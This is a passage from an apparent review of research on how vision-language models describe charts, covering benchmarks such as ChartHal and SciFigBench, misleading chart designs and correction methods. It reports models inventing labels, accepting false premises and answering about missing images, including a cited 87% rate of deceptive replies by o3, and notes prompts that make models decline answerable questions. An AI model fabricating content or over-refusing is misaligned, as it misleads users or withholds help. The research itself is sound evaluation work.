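Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest overall score, 54.24%, although it got barely half of the normal questions right. GPT-5-mini did best on normal questions but passed only about one in eight of the unanswerable ones.

A program that declined every question in suitable words would be useless, but it could score up to 77%, far above any of the models.

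The ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions. Based on the published figures, Qwen2.5-VL-72B beats GPT-5 only if more than about 39% of the questions are unanswerable. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use, so most people would get more correct replies from GPT-5. But they would also get more invented answers when they asked for something the chart didn't show.

Even the 70.71% only partly measures chart reading. Of the 239 normal questions, 75 are open-ended, and GPT-4o graded the answers to those on plausible reasoning and suitable caution instead of factual correctness.

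### Attempts to reduce invented answers

More reasoning made little difference. Raising GPT-5's effort from the default to high gave one more correct reply out of 1,062. GPT-5-mini lost three, o4-mini gained four, and GPT-5-nano gained the most, with 20. Wang, Cui and colleagues suggest that the model reasons from an initial misreading, as Surge AI found with Chartography. This would explain errors on normal questions, but it is less convincing for irrelevant ones, where the model only has to detect that the chart is about something else.

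They also tested three existing methods for reducing hallucination:

- HA-DPO trains a model to prefer accurate text about an image over hallucinated text.
- VCD compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy, and favours words that depend on the original.
- Woodpecker checks a finished answer with the help of other software, including an object detector, and corrects it.

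LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and much older model, had an overall score of 4.1%. HA-DPO left the rounded score unchanged, with one fewer question right, while VCD raised it to 6.8% and Woodpecker to 11.2%. The model originally got only 12% of normal questions right, so the gains may not apply to stronger models. Woodpecker lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's overall score from 54.2% to 51.4% and its score on normal questions from 50.6% to 43.1%. Object detectors learn mainly from photographs, so it isn't surprising that Woodpecker's could damage correct answers about charts.

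One added instruction had a far larger effect. CharXiv has some unanswerable questions of its own, and its standard prompt tells models how to reply if they think a question has no answer. That instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on these questions from 1.4% to 76.0%, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 18.0% to 56.6%.

Wang, Cui and colleagues left such instructions out of ChartHal because people rarely include them, and because they believe the instructions make models decline too readily. The smaller model gained more from the instruction, which fits that belief, since a smaller model is unlikely to be better at noticing what a chart lacks. But the comparison includes only 19 distinct questions, all unanswerable, so it can't show how often the instruction would make models decline questions they would otherwise answer well.

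### SciFigBench and its description score

Oamen and colleagues took 250 figures from 187 research papers: 99 bar charts, 99 line charts and 52 pie charts. Between March and May 2026, they tested eight models on the original figures and on altered versions.

They scored descriptions with a method adapted from MQM, a system for grading translations. GPT-4o compares each description with the image, an expert's description and a checklist of 14 items for a bar chart, 15 for a line chart or 11 for a pie chart. A major error of accuracy or completeness costs 5 points and a minor one costs 2. Errors of clarity cost half as much. If P is the total penalty and N is the number of checklist items, the score is

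MQM = 100 − 100 × P / (5 × N)

with a minimum of 0. Suppose a model describes the library chart and gives North's figures to South, which counts as a major error, and also misstates where the axis ends, which counts as a minor one. The penalty is 5 + 2 = 7, and with 14 items the score is 100 − 700/70 = 90.

GPT-5.2's average score of 91.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.2 would correspond to a little over one major error on a bar chart. Both models did best on bar charts and worst on line charts.

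The score is poor at detecting invented content. Human annotators checked 120 descriptions by four of the models and found invented content in 30 of them. GPT-4o had flagged only two of those 30. GPT-4o was much better at detecting wrong numbers, which it caught in 47 of the 55 descriptions where the annotators had found them.

GPT-4o's scores differed from the annotators' by 15 points on average, and by 25.6 points for GPT-5.2's descriptions. Oamen and colleagues describe GPT-4o as harsher than the annotators. But if it scored GPT-5.2 25.6 points lower than they did, its average for the checked descriptions was at most 74.4 out of 100, well short of 91.6. Either the checked figures were unusually hard or GPT-4o was more lenient than the annotators. Gemini was not among the four models checked, so nobody has compared its small deficit with human scores. GPT-5.2 and Gemini are best treated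 as about equal at describing clear charts.

### Unreadable labels

For the next test, Oamen and colleagues blurred one piece of text in each figure. GPT-4o proposed which text to blur, and human reviewers confirmed or replaced its choices.

In 228 figures, a reader could not work out the missing text from the rest of the chart. Blurring "South" in the library chart's legend would have this effect, because nothing else identifies the second library. Admittance is the share of replies in which the model acknowledges that something is unreadable.

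In another 215 figures, a reader could infer the missing text. For example, if "2024" were unreadable on the library chart's axis, a reader could work it out from its position between 2023 and 2025. For these figures, Oamen and colleagues measured inductance, their term for the share of the model's stated answers that were correct.

Each model received a direct question about the blurred text, with no mention of the blur, and a separate request for an ordinary description of the figure.

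| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Description score, original figures | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Description score, unrecoverable text blurred | 81.7 | 84.6 |
| Admittance, direct question | 8% | 71% |
| Admittance, free description | 23% | 59% |
| Inductance, direct question | 59% | 66% |
| Inductance, free description | 77% | 73% |

In one example, the blurred label was "Academic Funding". GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart, and gave no sign that it couldn't read the label. None of the other six models acknowledged the problem in more than 19% of replies to direct questions. (One figure caption in the paper gives Gemini's rate as 90%, but the results table, the abstract and the main text all give 71%.)

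Oamen and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 fabricated an answer in 96% of cases. GPT-4o judged fabrication and admittance separately, so a reply such as "The label is blurred, but it appears to be Customer Support" counts as both. Since the 96% fabrication rate and 8% admittance rate add up to 104%, at least 4% of the replies did both, which is at least half of those that acknowledged the problem. GPT-5.2 said that it couldn't read the label and gave no answer in at most about 4% of cases. Gemini may likewise have given an answer in some of the 71% of cases where it acknowledged the problem.

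These guesses were seldom right. When the text was unrecoverable, between 5% and 14% of the models' answers were correct.

The rates for free descriptions need a different interpretation because a description can omit the blurred label. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the blur in 23% of its descriptions, but it didn't necessarily invent a label in the other 77%. An omission usually does less harm than an invented label, although a reader wouldn't know that anything was missing.

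The inductance figures show that a rule of never guessing would also have a drawback, because a good description should include labels that can be inferred. But 41% of GPT-5.2's direct answers about inferable text were wrong, and a reader who couldn't see the chart couldn't tell an inferred label from one the model had read.

The comparison between the two models was not quite equal, because Gemini could write up to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) per reply, while the others were limited to 2,048. The higher limit could have given Gemini more room to examine the image, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of 63 percentage points.

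### False premises and false captions

Resistance, the third of Oamen and colleagues' measures, is how well a model holds to the chart when the text around it is misleading. They wrote three misleading questions for each figure. For the library chart, these might be:

- "How far below the target line was North in 2025?" (there is no target line)
- "Given that North had about 70,000 visits in 2025, how many more was that than South?" (North had 55,000)
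- "Is the fall in visits to North statistically significant?" (the chart can't show this)

A reply scores 1 if the model rejects the premise or says the information is missing, 0.5 if it hedges, and 0 if it goes along with the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.91, GPT-5.2 0.81, and Phi-4 Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, 0.21.

Models had the least trouble with questions that needed information from outside the chart. Five of the eight did worse with an imaginary chart element than with a wrong number. GPT-5.2 was an exception and did slightly worse with wrong numbers, at 0.75 compared with 0.77. Oamen and colleagues compare the effect of imaginary elements to research on eyewitnesses, in which asking about "the broken headlight" led people to remember one that never existed.

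These scores look much better than GPT-5's 19.5% on ChartHal's contradictory questions. GPT-5.2 is a newer model, but the SciFigBench prompt also told models to say so clearly if a question asked about something not in the figure, and ChartHal's did not. Given how one instruction affected the Qwen models, I would attribute a good part of the difference to the prompt.

False captions are closer to what happens when software summarizes a document and attaches the wrong text to a figure. For 100 figures, GPT-4o rewrote the caption so that about 70% of it stayed true and two or three claims became false. The models then received each figure with its rewritten caption and described the figure. The resistance score is the share of false claims on which the description followed the image, excluding claims it didn't address.

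GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 0.89, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.74 and Phi-4 scored 0.05. A model that scores 0.89 repeats about one in nine of the caption's false claims in its description. Captions contain 2.9 false claims on average, so up to 29% of descriptions would repeat at least one if the errors were independent. The share would be lower if the errors clustered or if the descriptions left some claims out.

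The two leading models resisted false numbers better than false trends. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 on numbers and 0.84 on trends, while Gemini scored 0.95 and 0.80. A wrong number conflicts with a particular mark on the chart, while a word such as "steadily" leaves more room for interpretation. However, the samples for each type of claim are small, and the uncertainty ranges for numbers and trends overlap for GPT-5.2, though not for Gemini.

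All eight models scored higher on description with a partly false caption than with no caption. GPT-5.2 rose from 89.6 to 91.3, and even Phi-4 rose from 59.5 to 61.7 while repeating nearly every false claim it addressed. The true parts of the caption helped the models cover more of the checklist, which outweighed the penalty for the false parts. Anyone choosing a model or a prompt by description score alone would miss the false claims.

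### Why models answer anyway

Oamen and colleagues suggest that the cause is a "must answer" bias. Developers train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people may rate a definite answer as more helpful than an admission that the chart is unreadable. If so, a model would hedge less when answering a direct question than when describing the chart freely.

GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation. It acknowledged the blur in 23% of descriptions but only 8% of replies to direct questions about the same 228 images. So for at least 15% of the images, it acknowledged the blur when describing the figure but not when answering a question about it. Poor vision can't easily explain those cases. But the standard description prompt told models not to speculate about the meaning of the data, which may have encouraged caution. Gemini also showed the opposite pattern, acknowledging the blur more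 often in answers than in descriptions.

Oamen and colleagues say their design can't distinguish the effect of pressure to answer from a failure to perceive the image, or show whether a failure comes from the visual encoder or the language model. To do that, researchers would have to change the prompt or the training while keeping the images the same.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on general images, keeping each image and unanswerable question fixed and changing only the instructions. Asking the models to decline when the image lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. An irrelevant instruction about harmful requests changed refusals by between −2 and +13 points. The models therefore responded to what the instruction meant, not just to the longer prompt.

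Since the images never changed, how well the models read them can't fully explain the original answers. But a refusal doesn't prove that a model has detected what is missing, because a vague instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered", which didn't mention evidence, also raised refusals by 18 to 41 points. Suresh and colleagues found that further training raised refusals even more but sometimes produced replies that declined and then answered anyway, much like GPT-5.2's replies about blurred labels.

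Larger models also decline to answer more often when the prompt warns of consequences for wrong answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested models on university-level science questions altered so that nobody could answer them, for example by hiding part of an image. Under a standard prompt, GPT-5 declined 4.9% of the unanswerable questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. With the warning, the rates rose to 37.2% for GPT-5 and 41.7% for Claude. The warning also lowered GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions from 68.3% to 61.8%, but lowered Claude's by only one point.

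Adding a second copy of the model to verify each answer had a larger effect but also a larger downside. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones dropped from 60.7% to 38.2%. Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models were more likely to decline when evidence was absent than when it was degraded or contradictory, in which case they tried to interpret what was there. A chart with one blurred label, or with a caption that contradicts the bars, is therefore harder for models to handle correctly than a chart that lacks the relevant data.

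### Missing charts and newer models

OpenAI tested the extreme case by removing the images from CharXiv and asking the questions anyway. Its GPT-5 system card reports that the earlier o3 model gave a deceptive reply 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 in thinking mode. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The two models differ in other ways too, but this is good evidence that training can greatly reduce the problem for charts.

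The improvement did not last in GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it attempted an answer to 88.8% of the questions when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as giving only a whole number, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of declining to answer. That can only be part of the cause, because under looser rules the rate was still 54%, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.1. Software that turns charts into tables or captions often imposes strict formats, so its prompts should include a permitted way to say that a value is missing.

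Neither ChartHal nor SciFigBench covers the leading models of late 2026. The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't include the missing-image test, but they do report that, in conversations about health, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at asking a question when the answer could change the result, but its examples are everyday tasks, not charts.

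Other companies' models have the same problem as OpenAI's. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses the word "mirage" for a reply based on an image that the model never received. In at least one of its tests, most of the leading models confidently answered questions about missing images 90% to 100% of the time. If a chart fails to upload, the user could still get a plausible description of it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports a detectable signal inside models when they produce mirages, which might eventually allow software to warn the user.

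*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that eliminated invented answers about blank images. However, the trained models sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images, and most of the remaining invented answers occurred when the model was given a real image of the right kind but not the one the question was about. For a tool that summarises reports, the equivalent would be a bar chart from the wrong page that looks like a reasonable source for the answer.

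## Charts that are themselves misleading

SciFigBench used sound charts with false captions. A chart's design can also mislead, even when every number behind it is correct. A description of such a chart can match what is drawn and still misrepresent the data.

### Three designs that distort

Suppose a bar chart shows two values, 50 and 55, on an axis that starts at 48 instead of 0. The bars are 2 and 7 units tall. The second bar is three and a half times as tall as the first, although its value is only 10% larger. If the axis starts at a, the ratio of the heights is

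(y₂ − a) / (y₁ − a)

This equals the ratio of the values when a is 0, and it grows without limit as a approaches the smaller value. Edward Tufte's "lie factor" measures such distortion by dividing the size of the effect in the drawing by its size in the data. Here it is 250% / 10%, or 25.

When a bar chart's axis is truncated, one bar can look more than three times as tall as another even though the values are much closer. Saying "the second value is more than triple the first" then matches the bar heights but overstates the difference between the values. A model that reads the axis labels can still get both numbers right, so a truncated axis mainly affects words such as "far higher".

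An inverted axis puts low values at the top. If a line chart of visits to the North library had 100,000 at the bottom and 0 at the top, the line would climb as visits fell from 64,000 to 55,000. A description based on the slope would report growth, which is a trend error.

A dual-axis chart plots two series on separate scales. Suppose North's line uses a left-hand axis from 50,000 to 70,000 visits, and South's uses a right-hand axis from 28,000 to 34,000. North's line falls from 70% to 25% of the chart's height, while South's climbs from 33% to 83%. North still had 22,000 more visits than South in 2025, but the chart appears to show South overtaking North because the lines cross between 2023 and 2024.

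### Accuracy on misleading and ordinary charts

In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025; published at ACL 2026) compared how well 19 models from 2023 and 2024 answered questions about misleading and ordinary charts. The 143 misleading charts have 17 kinds of design flaw. Of these, 45 came from CALVI and 56 from CHARTOM, both tests for human readers, and the other 42 were real charts from the web, for which the team wrote new questions. The 124 ordinary charts came from CALVI, CHARTOM and VLAT, a standard test of how well people read charts.

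The models averaged 26.4% on the misleading charts, barely above the 25.6% expected from random guessing. Their average was about 24 points higher on ordinary charts. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 39.9% on misleading charts and 71.8% on ordinary ones.

CHARTOM plots the same data in a misleading chart and an ordinary one, so harder questions can't explain the gap in its part of the test, though they could explain some of it elsewhere. On those pairs, 14 of the 19 models scored more than 20 points lower on the misleading version.

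Earlier studies had given CALVI and CHARTOM to people:

| Test | Readers | Ordinary charts | Misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | People | 80% | 39% |
| CALVI | Models, average | 52% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | People | 89% | 49% |
| CHARTOM | Models, average | 48% | 22% |

People did better than models overall, but the misleading designs roughly halved both groups' accuracy. The two groups struggled with different flaws. When a chart showed values as areas, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly and models 7.4%. With dual axes, models scored 35.5% and people only 16.1%. Models were tested on only five and eight of these charts, respectively, so the exact figures are unreliable.

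Models did somewhat better on the real charts, averaging 34.7%, but part of that was probably memory. Tonglet and colleagues picked out 22 of these questions that could be answered from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. Memory would help less with a chart of last month's figures.

Newer models improved on both kinds of chart without closing the gap. GPT-5 scored 55.9% on misleading charts and 89.5% on ordinary ones.

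In a second experiment, Tonglet and colleagues showed the 19 models four pairs of charts from a 2020 study of human readers. Each pair showed the same data in a fair chart and a misleading one. The models rated features such as the size of a difference on a scale from 1 to 6. A model that recognised the data should give both charts the same rating. Ratings differed reliably between the two versions for truncated bar charts and truncated line charts, but not for badly scaled bubbles or 3D pie charts. The average difference was similar to that of the people in the original study. The team calls these results preliminary because they tested only four pairs.

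### Which designs change a model's answer

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, ran a much larger test of the same kind. They drew 800 pairs of charts from ChartQA data tables, 100 for each of eight misleading designs. Ten models answered the same question about both charts in each pair, using a seven-point scale. The prompt gave no hint that anything might be wrong.

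Inverted axes changed the answers of all ten models by a statistically significant amount. Distorted aspect ratios, which make a line look steeper or flatter, affected nine models, and truncated axes affected seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most robust, with significant changes for only three designs. Its answers mentioned the inverted axis in 79 of 100 cases, while those of the open models never did.

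A changed answer doesn't show which answer was right, and a significant change can be small. In a 2026 extension, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, therefore calculated the correct answer from the data. Their Deception Score measures how much further from that answer a model moves when the chart is misleading:

Deception Score = average of (|M − G| − |O − G|)

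G is the correct option, O is the model's answer for the ordinary chart, and M is its answer for the misleading one. Suppose the correct option for North's visits is 3, "slight decrease", and a model picks 3 for the ordinary chart and 5, "slight increase", for the inverted one. These answers add 2 to the total before averaging.

On inverted axes, eight of the ten models scored between 1.97 and 2.61, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.18 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.39. No model scored above 0.66 on truncated axes, so inverted axes were far more damaging for most of these models. However, a model that gave every chart the same answer would score 0, so a score near 0 doesn't prove that a model reads charts well. Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the weakest models, scored exactly 0 on truncated and dual axes.

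Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, found the same weakness by looking at which wrong answers models chose. Their multiple-choice questions include an option that a reader misled by the design would pick. On charts with reversed or otherwise unconventional scales, 16 models picked that option 67% of the time, the correct one 24%, and another wrong one 9%. The models had mostly understood the question but went by how the chart looked. On charts with dual axes, their mistakes were more mixed: they picked the misleading option 36% of the time and another wrong one 31%. The best model overall scored 48%. Members of the public averaged 39% in the earlier CALVI study, but on different questions.

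In an open-ended description, a model could avoid repeating the chart's distortion by quoting the values, or make it worse by adding a word such as "soared".

### Six ways to correct the answer

In a third experiment, Tonglet and colleagues tried six corrections on three small open models. None of them required retraining:

- The prompt warns the model about the specific flaw in the chart.
- The model first writes out the axis labels, then answers with both the labels and the image.
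- It does the same with the data table instead of the labels.
- It does the same with the labels and the table together.
- The model extracts the table, and a text-only model answers from the table without seeing the chart.
- A text-only model writes code to redraw the chart from the extracted table, and the first model answers from the new drawing.

Each cell below gives accuracy on misleading charts, then on ordinary ones.

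| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.4% / 48.4% | 24.5% / 56.5% | 23.8% / 57.3% |
| Warning | 23.1% / 50.8% | 29.4% / 55.7% | 24.5% / 57.3% |
| Image and axis labels | 21.7% / 48.4% | 28.0% / 51.6% | 23.8% / 56.5% |
| Image and table | 28.0% / 50.0% | 21.0% / 46.8% | 25.9% / 50.8% |
| Image, labels and table | 28.0% / 47.6% | 23.8% / 49.2% | 25.2% / 54.8% |
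| Table only | 42.0% / 41.1% | 39.9% / 47.6% | 44.1% / 52.4% |
| Redrawn chart | 32.2% / 46.0% | 39.2% / 53.2% | 25.9% / 52.4% |

Answering from the table alone helped most, raising scores on misleading charts by 15 to 20 points. It also lowered scores on ordinary charts by 5 to 9 points because the extracted tables contained errors. By these figures, using it on every chart would help overall only if at least 19% to 37% of the charts were misleading, depending on the model. Redrawing gave reliable gains for two of the three models, and its losses on ordinary charts were small enough to be due to chance.

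The table helped little while the original image was still present, because the models relied on the image. Even a warning that named the exact flaw added at most five points.

Both successful methods depend on extracting the data table correctly from the misleading chart. Tonglet and colleagues checked the tables InternVL2.5-8B extracted by hand. The model got 17 of 21 right for charts with truncated axes, but only 4 of 26 for inverted axes and none of 8 for dual axes. In one dual-axis chart, it read both lines against the left-hand axis, then switched to the right-hand axis for the last year. These methods are therefore least reliable for the flaws most likely to reverse a trend or comparison.

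Extracting tables and redrawing charts also did little for GPT-5-mini, a stronger model. When the small text-only model answered from tables that GPT-5-mini had extracted, accuracy was 9 points lower on misleading charts and 20 points lower on ordinary ones than when GPT-5-mini read the charts itself. Redrawing the charts changed GPT-5-mini's scores by about three points in either direction.

Mahbub and colleagues (2026) had more success with a method that keeps the image. The model first fills in a structured record of the chart, including its values and the range and direction of its axes, then answers using both the record and the image. The Deception Score fell for eight of the ten models, including GPT-4o (from 0.50 to 0.26) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.10 to 0.02). It rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes recorded that an axis was inverted but still answered from the slope.

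The researchers say the method gives no hint of deception, but the record's optional field for "visual warnings" is at least a mild hint. The score is also a difference between two errors, so it would fall if the method made answers about ordinary charts worse. It can't show the kind of drawback that Tonglet and colleagues measured.

### Warning the reader

Researchers test whether a model detects misleading charts separately from whether it reads them correctly, because a model can answer correctly without warning the reader, or warn the reader and still misread the chart.

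Lo and Qu (2024), in *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, tested nine prompts on four early multimodal models, starting with five kinds of flaw and increasing to 21. The models identified many of the flaws and often asked for more context, which helped them spot doubtful sources. Longer lists of flaws made the prompts and answers unwieldy, and performance declined. For the last prompt, Lo and Qu split the task into a multi-round conversation.

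*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misviz, a larger test with 2,604 real charts and 12 kinds of flaw. OpenAI's o3 caught 90% of the misleading charts, and 87% of its warnings were right. It named exactly the right set of flaws for 59% of the misleading charts.

Those figures look better than they would in ordinary use, because 69% of the Misviz charts are misleading. The published results imply that o3 also flagged about 31% of the sound charts. If only 100 charts in 1,000 were misleading, o3 would flag about 90 of them and about 280 of the 900 sound ones, so about three out of four warnings would be false.

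Models from late 2025 still gave many false warnings. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, found that GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash beat the general public on most questions about ordinary charts. The researchers then gave the models a list of flaws and asked which ones each chart had. In 285 charts that the researchers had corrected, Claude reported 250 flaws, GPT-5.2 reported 418, and Gemini reported 625, or about two per chart. Some of these complaints may have been fair, because the most common one across the three models was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of taste.

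In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, on 2,336 tweets with charts about COVID-19, half of them misleading. Here too, when the models had no prior information about whether a chart was misleading, they gave much the same explanations of what was wrong for misleading and sound charts. A plausible warning is therefore weak evidence that a chart has a problem.

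### Whether a description should mention the flaw

The description "The second value is 10% higher" is faithful to the data for the bars at 50 and 55, and it may be all a reader needs. But someone who also looks at the chart will see one bar much taller than the other and may conclude that the description is wrong. Mentioning the axis would explain the difference.

Calling the chart misleading is riskier. Besides the false warnings, the label can imply that the designer meant to deceive, but Blasilli and Angelini point out that a truncated axis can be deliberate or a mistake. It can also be a sensible choice, especially in a line chart where small changes matter. A tool such as *MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025), which explains flaws and offers corrections, is more useful to someone who has asked for a critique than to someone who wants a summary.

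A description can avoid this judgement by stating how the chart is built: "The values are 50 and 55. The axis starts at 48, so the bars exaggerate the difference." For an inverted axis, it could say that lower values are at the top and that visits fell. These axis details are L1 facts and take only a few words. The description should include them whenever the design changes how large a difference looks or which way a trend seems to go.

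Dual-axis charts need more care because the description has to say which line belongs to which axis, and it should not treat a crossing as one series overtaking the other. A model that matches a line to the wrong axis would get this explanation wrong too, giving the reader a false account that sounds unusually careful.

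## Methods for making descriptions more accurate

A model can explain how an inverted axis works only if it has read the axis correctly. General-purpose fixes for hallucination did little on ChartHal, and redrawing a misleading chart helped only when the extracted data were right. Researchers have since concentrated on improving how models read charts, by having the models recover the data table before writing, merge several readings, learn from better examples, and measure the image with software.

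### Correcting a caption against a recovered table

Huang and colleagues built C2TFEC to correct the captions from their 2023 audit. A small chart model first converts the image into a title and a data table. GPT-4 then compares the caption with the table, lists the errors it finds, and rewrites the caption. Anyone can read the table and the error list to see why a number changed.

One caption in the audit wrongly named crime (44%) and rising prices (40%) as the most important issues in an opinion poll. When GPT-4V tried to correct the caption from the image, it only changed the order of the issues. C2TFEC replaced them with the correct ones, health and social security (47%) and the environment (39%).

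Huang and colleagues scored each group of captions with the automatic checker that had best matched human judgments on that group. The ChartVE score is the average probability that the chart supports the caption, while the GPT-4V and Bard scores are the share of captions each model accepts.

| Captions by | Checker | Uncorrected | GPT-4V's corrections | C2TFEC | DePlot's tables with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
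| GPT-4V and Bard | ChartVE | 31.1% | 33.3% | 34.3% | 32.5% |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | GPT-4V | 23.5% | 52.4% | 39.3% | 22.5% |
| Small chart models | Bard | 43.1% | 76.6% | 81.1% | 70.3% |

GPT-4V did better only in the second row, where it was grading its own corrections. The audit's annotators then checked corrected captions for 30 charts from each group and found about half as many errors overall in C2TFEC's as in GPT-4V's. Trend errors almost disappeared. GPT-4V was better at removing information from outside the chart, perhaps because it had the whole image and not just a table.

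The last column shows the effect of correcting captions with inaccurate tables. On a 100-point measure of table accuracy, C2TFEC's tables scored 84 on VisText charts and DePlot's scored 16. Correcting the second group of captions with DePlot's tables did not make them more accurate. Those captions had been generated from DePlot's tables, so GPT-4 was checking the errors against the tables that had caused them. DePlot's tables did help with the small models' captions, many of which contained nonsense that GPT-4 could probably fix without accurate numbers.

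An inaccurate table does more harm in a corrector than in a critic like the one in ChaTS-Pi, because a corrector would replace a correct sentence with a false one, while the critic would only delete it.

### Merging several readings

A model often extracts different data from the same chart on different runs. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) ran TinyChart, a small chart model, 20 times on each of 1,000 charts. The extracted tables differed at least once for 99.4% of the charts, and the number of rows or columns varied for 49%.

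One method asks a language model for several tables of a chart's values and combines them into one. It groups row and column labels with similar spelling, so "North library" and "North Library" become one row. It drops labels that appear in fewer than 20% of the tables, then takes the median of the values in each cell. It stops asking for new tables once at least 95% of the cells change by no more than 1% in two consecutive updates, or after 20 tables.

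Suppose five readings of North's 2025 bar are 12, 54, 55, 55 and 60. The median is 55, the correct value, while the mean is 47.2 because of the stray 12. In a test with Llama 4 Scout, taking the mean of several readings gave almost no improvement over a single reading.

Taking the median of several readings does not correct an error that most of them share. If a model's five readings of a value are 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61, the median is 60 even when the true value is far from 60, and the close agreement makes the result look reliable. Berkane and colleagues suggest using disagreement between readings as a warning sign, but its correlation with accuracy was only between −0.30 and −0.37.

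They measured accuracy with RMS-F1, the same measure that Huang and colleagues used for their tables. It treats a table as a set of entries, each with a row label, a column label and a value. After pairing the extracted entries with the true ones by their labels, it scores each pair:

s = (1 − label difference) × (1 − relative error of the value)

A value that is more than 10% off scores 0, and so does a label that differs too much. Precision is the total score divided by the number of extracted entries, and recall is the total score divided by the number of true entries. RMS-F1 combines them as an ordinary F1 score does.

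The library table has eight entries. Suppose a model gets six exactly right, reads 55 as 60, and leaves one out. The 60 is 9.1% too high, so it scores 0.909, which brings the total to 6.909. Precision is 6.909/7, recall is 6.909/8, and RMS-F1 is 0.92, or 92 on a 100-point scale.

Berkane and colleagues drew their 1,000 test charts from World Bank data, with no printed values and about seven times as many data points as ChartQA charts. They merged readings for five models and tested three leading models with a single reading:

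| Model | One reading | Merged readings |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 33.1 |
| DePlot | 23.1 | 24.6 |
| TinyChart | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | – |

The gains ranged from 0.8 to 8.1 points, but choosing a better model helped much more. Merged readings from Seed 1.6 Flash cost $14.63 for the whole test, while a single reading of each chart by Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $11.09 and scored twice as high. For the three general models, merging multiplied the cost by 4 to 16.

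The models rarely got the labels wrong. GPT-5.1 lost 22.8% of the possible score to value errors and 10.1% to data points that weren't in the chart. Most of the remaining loss, about 16%, must have come from points it missed. It did far worse on area charts (29.5) than on grouped bars (67.9), because the reader of a stacked area chart has to subtract one curve from another to get a value.

Merging reduced both value errors and missing points for Qwen3-VL and Seed 1.6 Flash. For Llama 4 Scout, it recovered missing points but slightly increased value errors. A description based on Llama's merged table could therefore cover more of the chart but get slightly more numbers wrong.

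### Training on captions limited to the chart

Models trained on Statista's summaries learned to add facts that weren't in the charts. *ChartCap* (2025) instead pairs 565,000 real charts, many from research papers, with captions that describe only what is visible. For each of nine chart types, the researchers listed what a caption should contain, such as the axes, the highest and lowest values, and the main trends. GPT-4o identified titles and trends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the values, and a smaller model turned the results into sentences.

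People checked only the 56,000 captions in the test set. In a sample of 100 charts, the models extracted the information correctly 94% of the time, so some false statements probably remain in the training captions.

The researchers trained Phi-3.5-vision, a small Microsoft model, on 509,000 of these pairs. Human raters preferred its captions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for accuracy, informativeness and lack of hallucinations. On VisText charts, they also preferred its captions to human-written ones. However, the raters often disagreed about which caption had fewer hallucinations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on this was 0.27 in the comparison with Claude and 0.22 in the comparison with human-written captions. The evidence that the model's captions were more faithful is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they were more informative.

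*ChartCap* also introduces the Visual Consistency Score, which needs no reference caption. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code to draw a chart from the caption alone. An image encoder then converts the original chart and the new drawing into vectors, v(I) and v(Î), and the score is the average similarity between them over N charts:

VCS = (1/N) × Σ cos(v(I), v(Î))

Training raised Phi-3.5-vision's score from 0.832 to 0.883. Training it instead on 250,000 of the charts' original captions lowered the score to 0.766, which suggests that caption quality mattered more than additional training on charts.

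People judging which of two captions was more accurate agreed with the score 77% of the time, compared with about 60% for BLEU. But the score is not very sensitive to wrong numbers. Correcting a false maximum or minimum raised it by only 1.3%, compared with 6.1% for correcting an invented axis. For the library chart, the caption "North fell steadily from 64,000 to 60,000" would produce a drawing much like the original, despite the value error.

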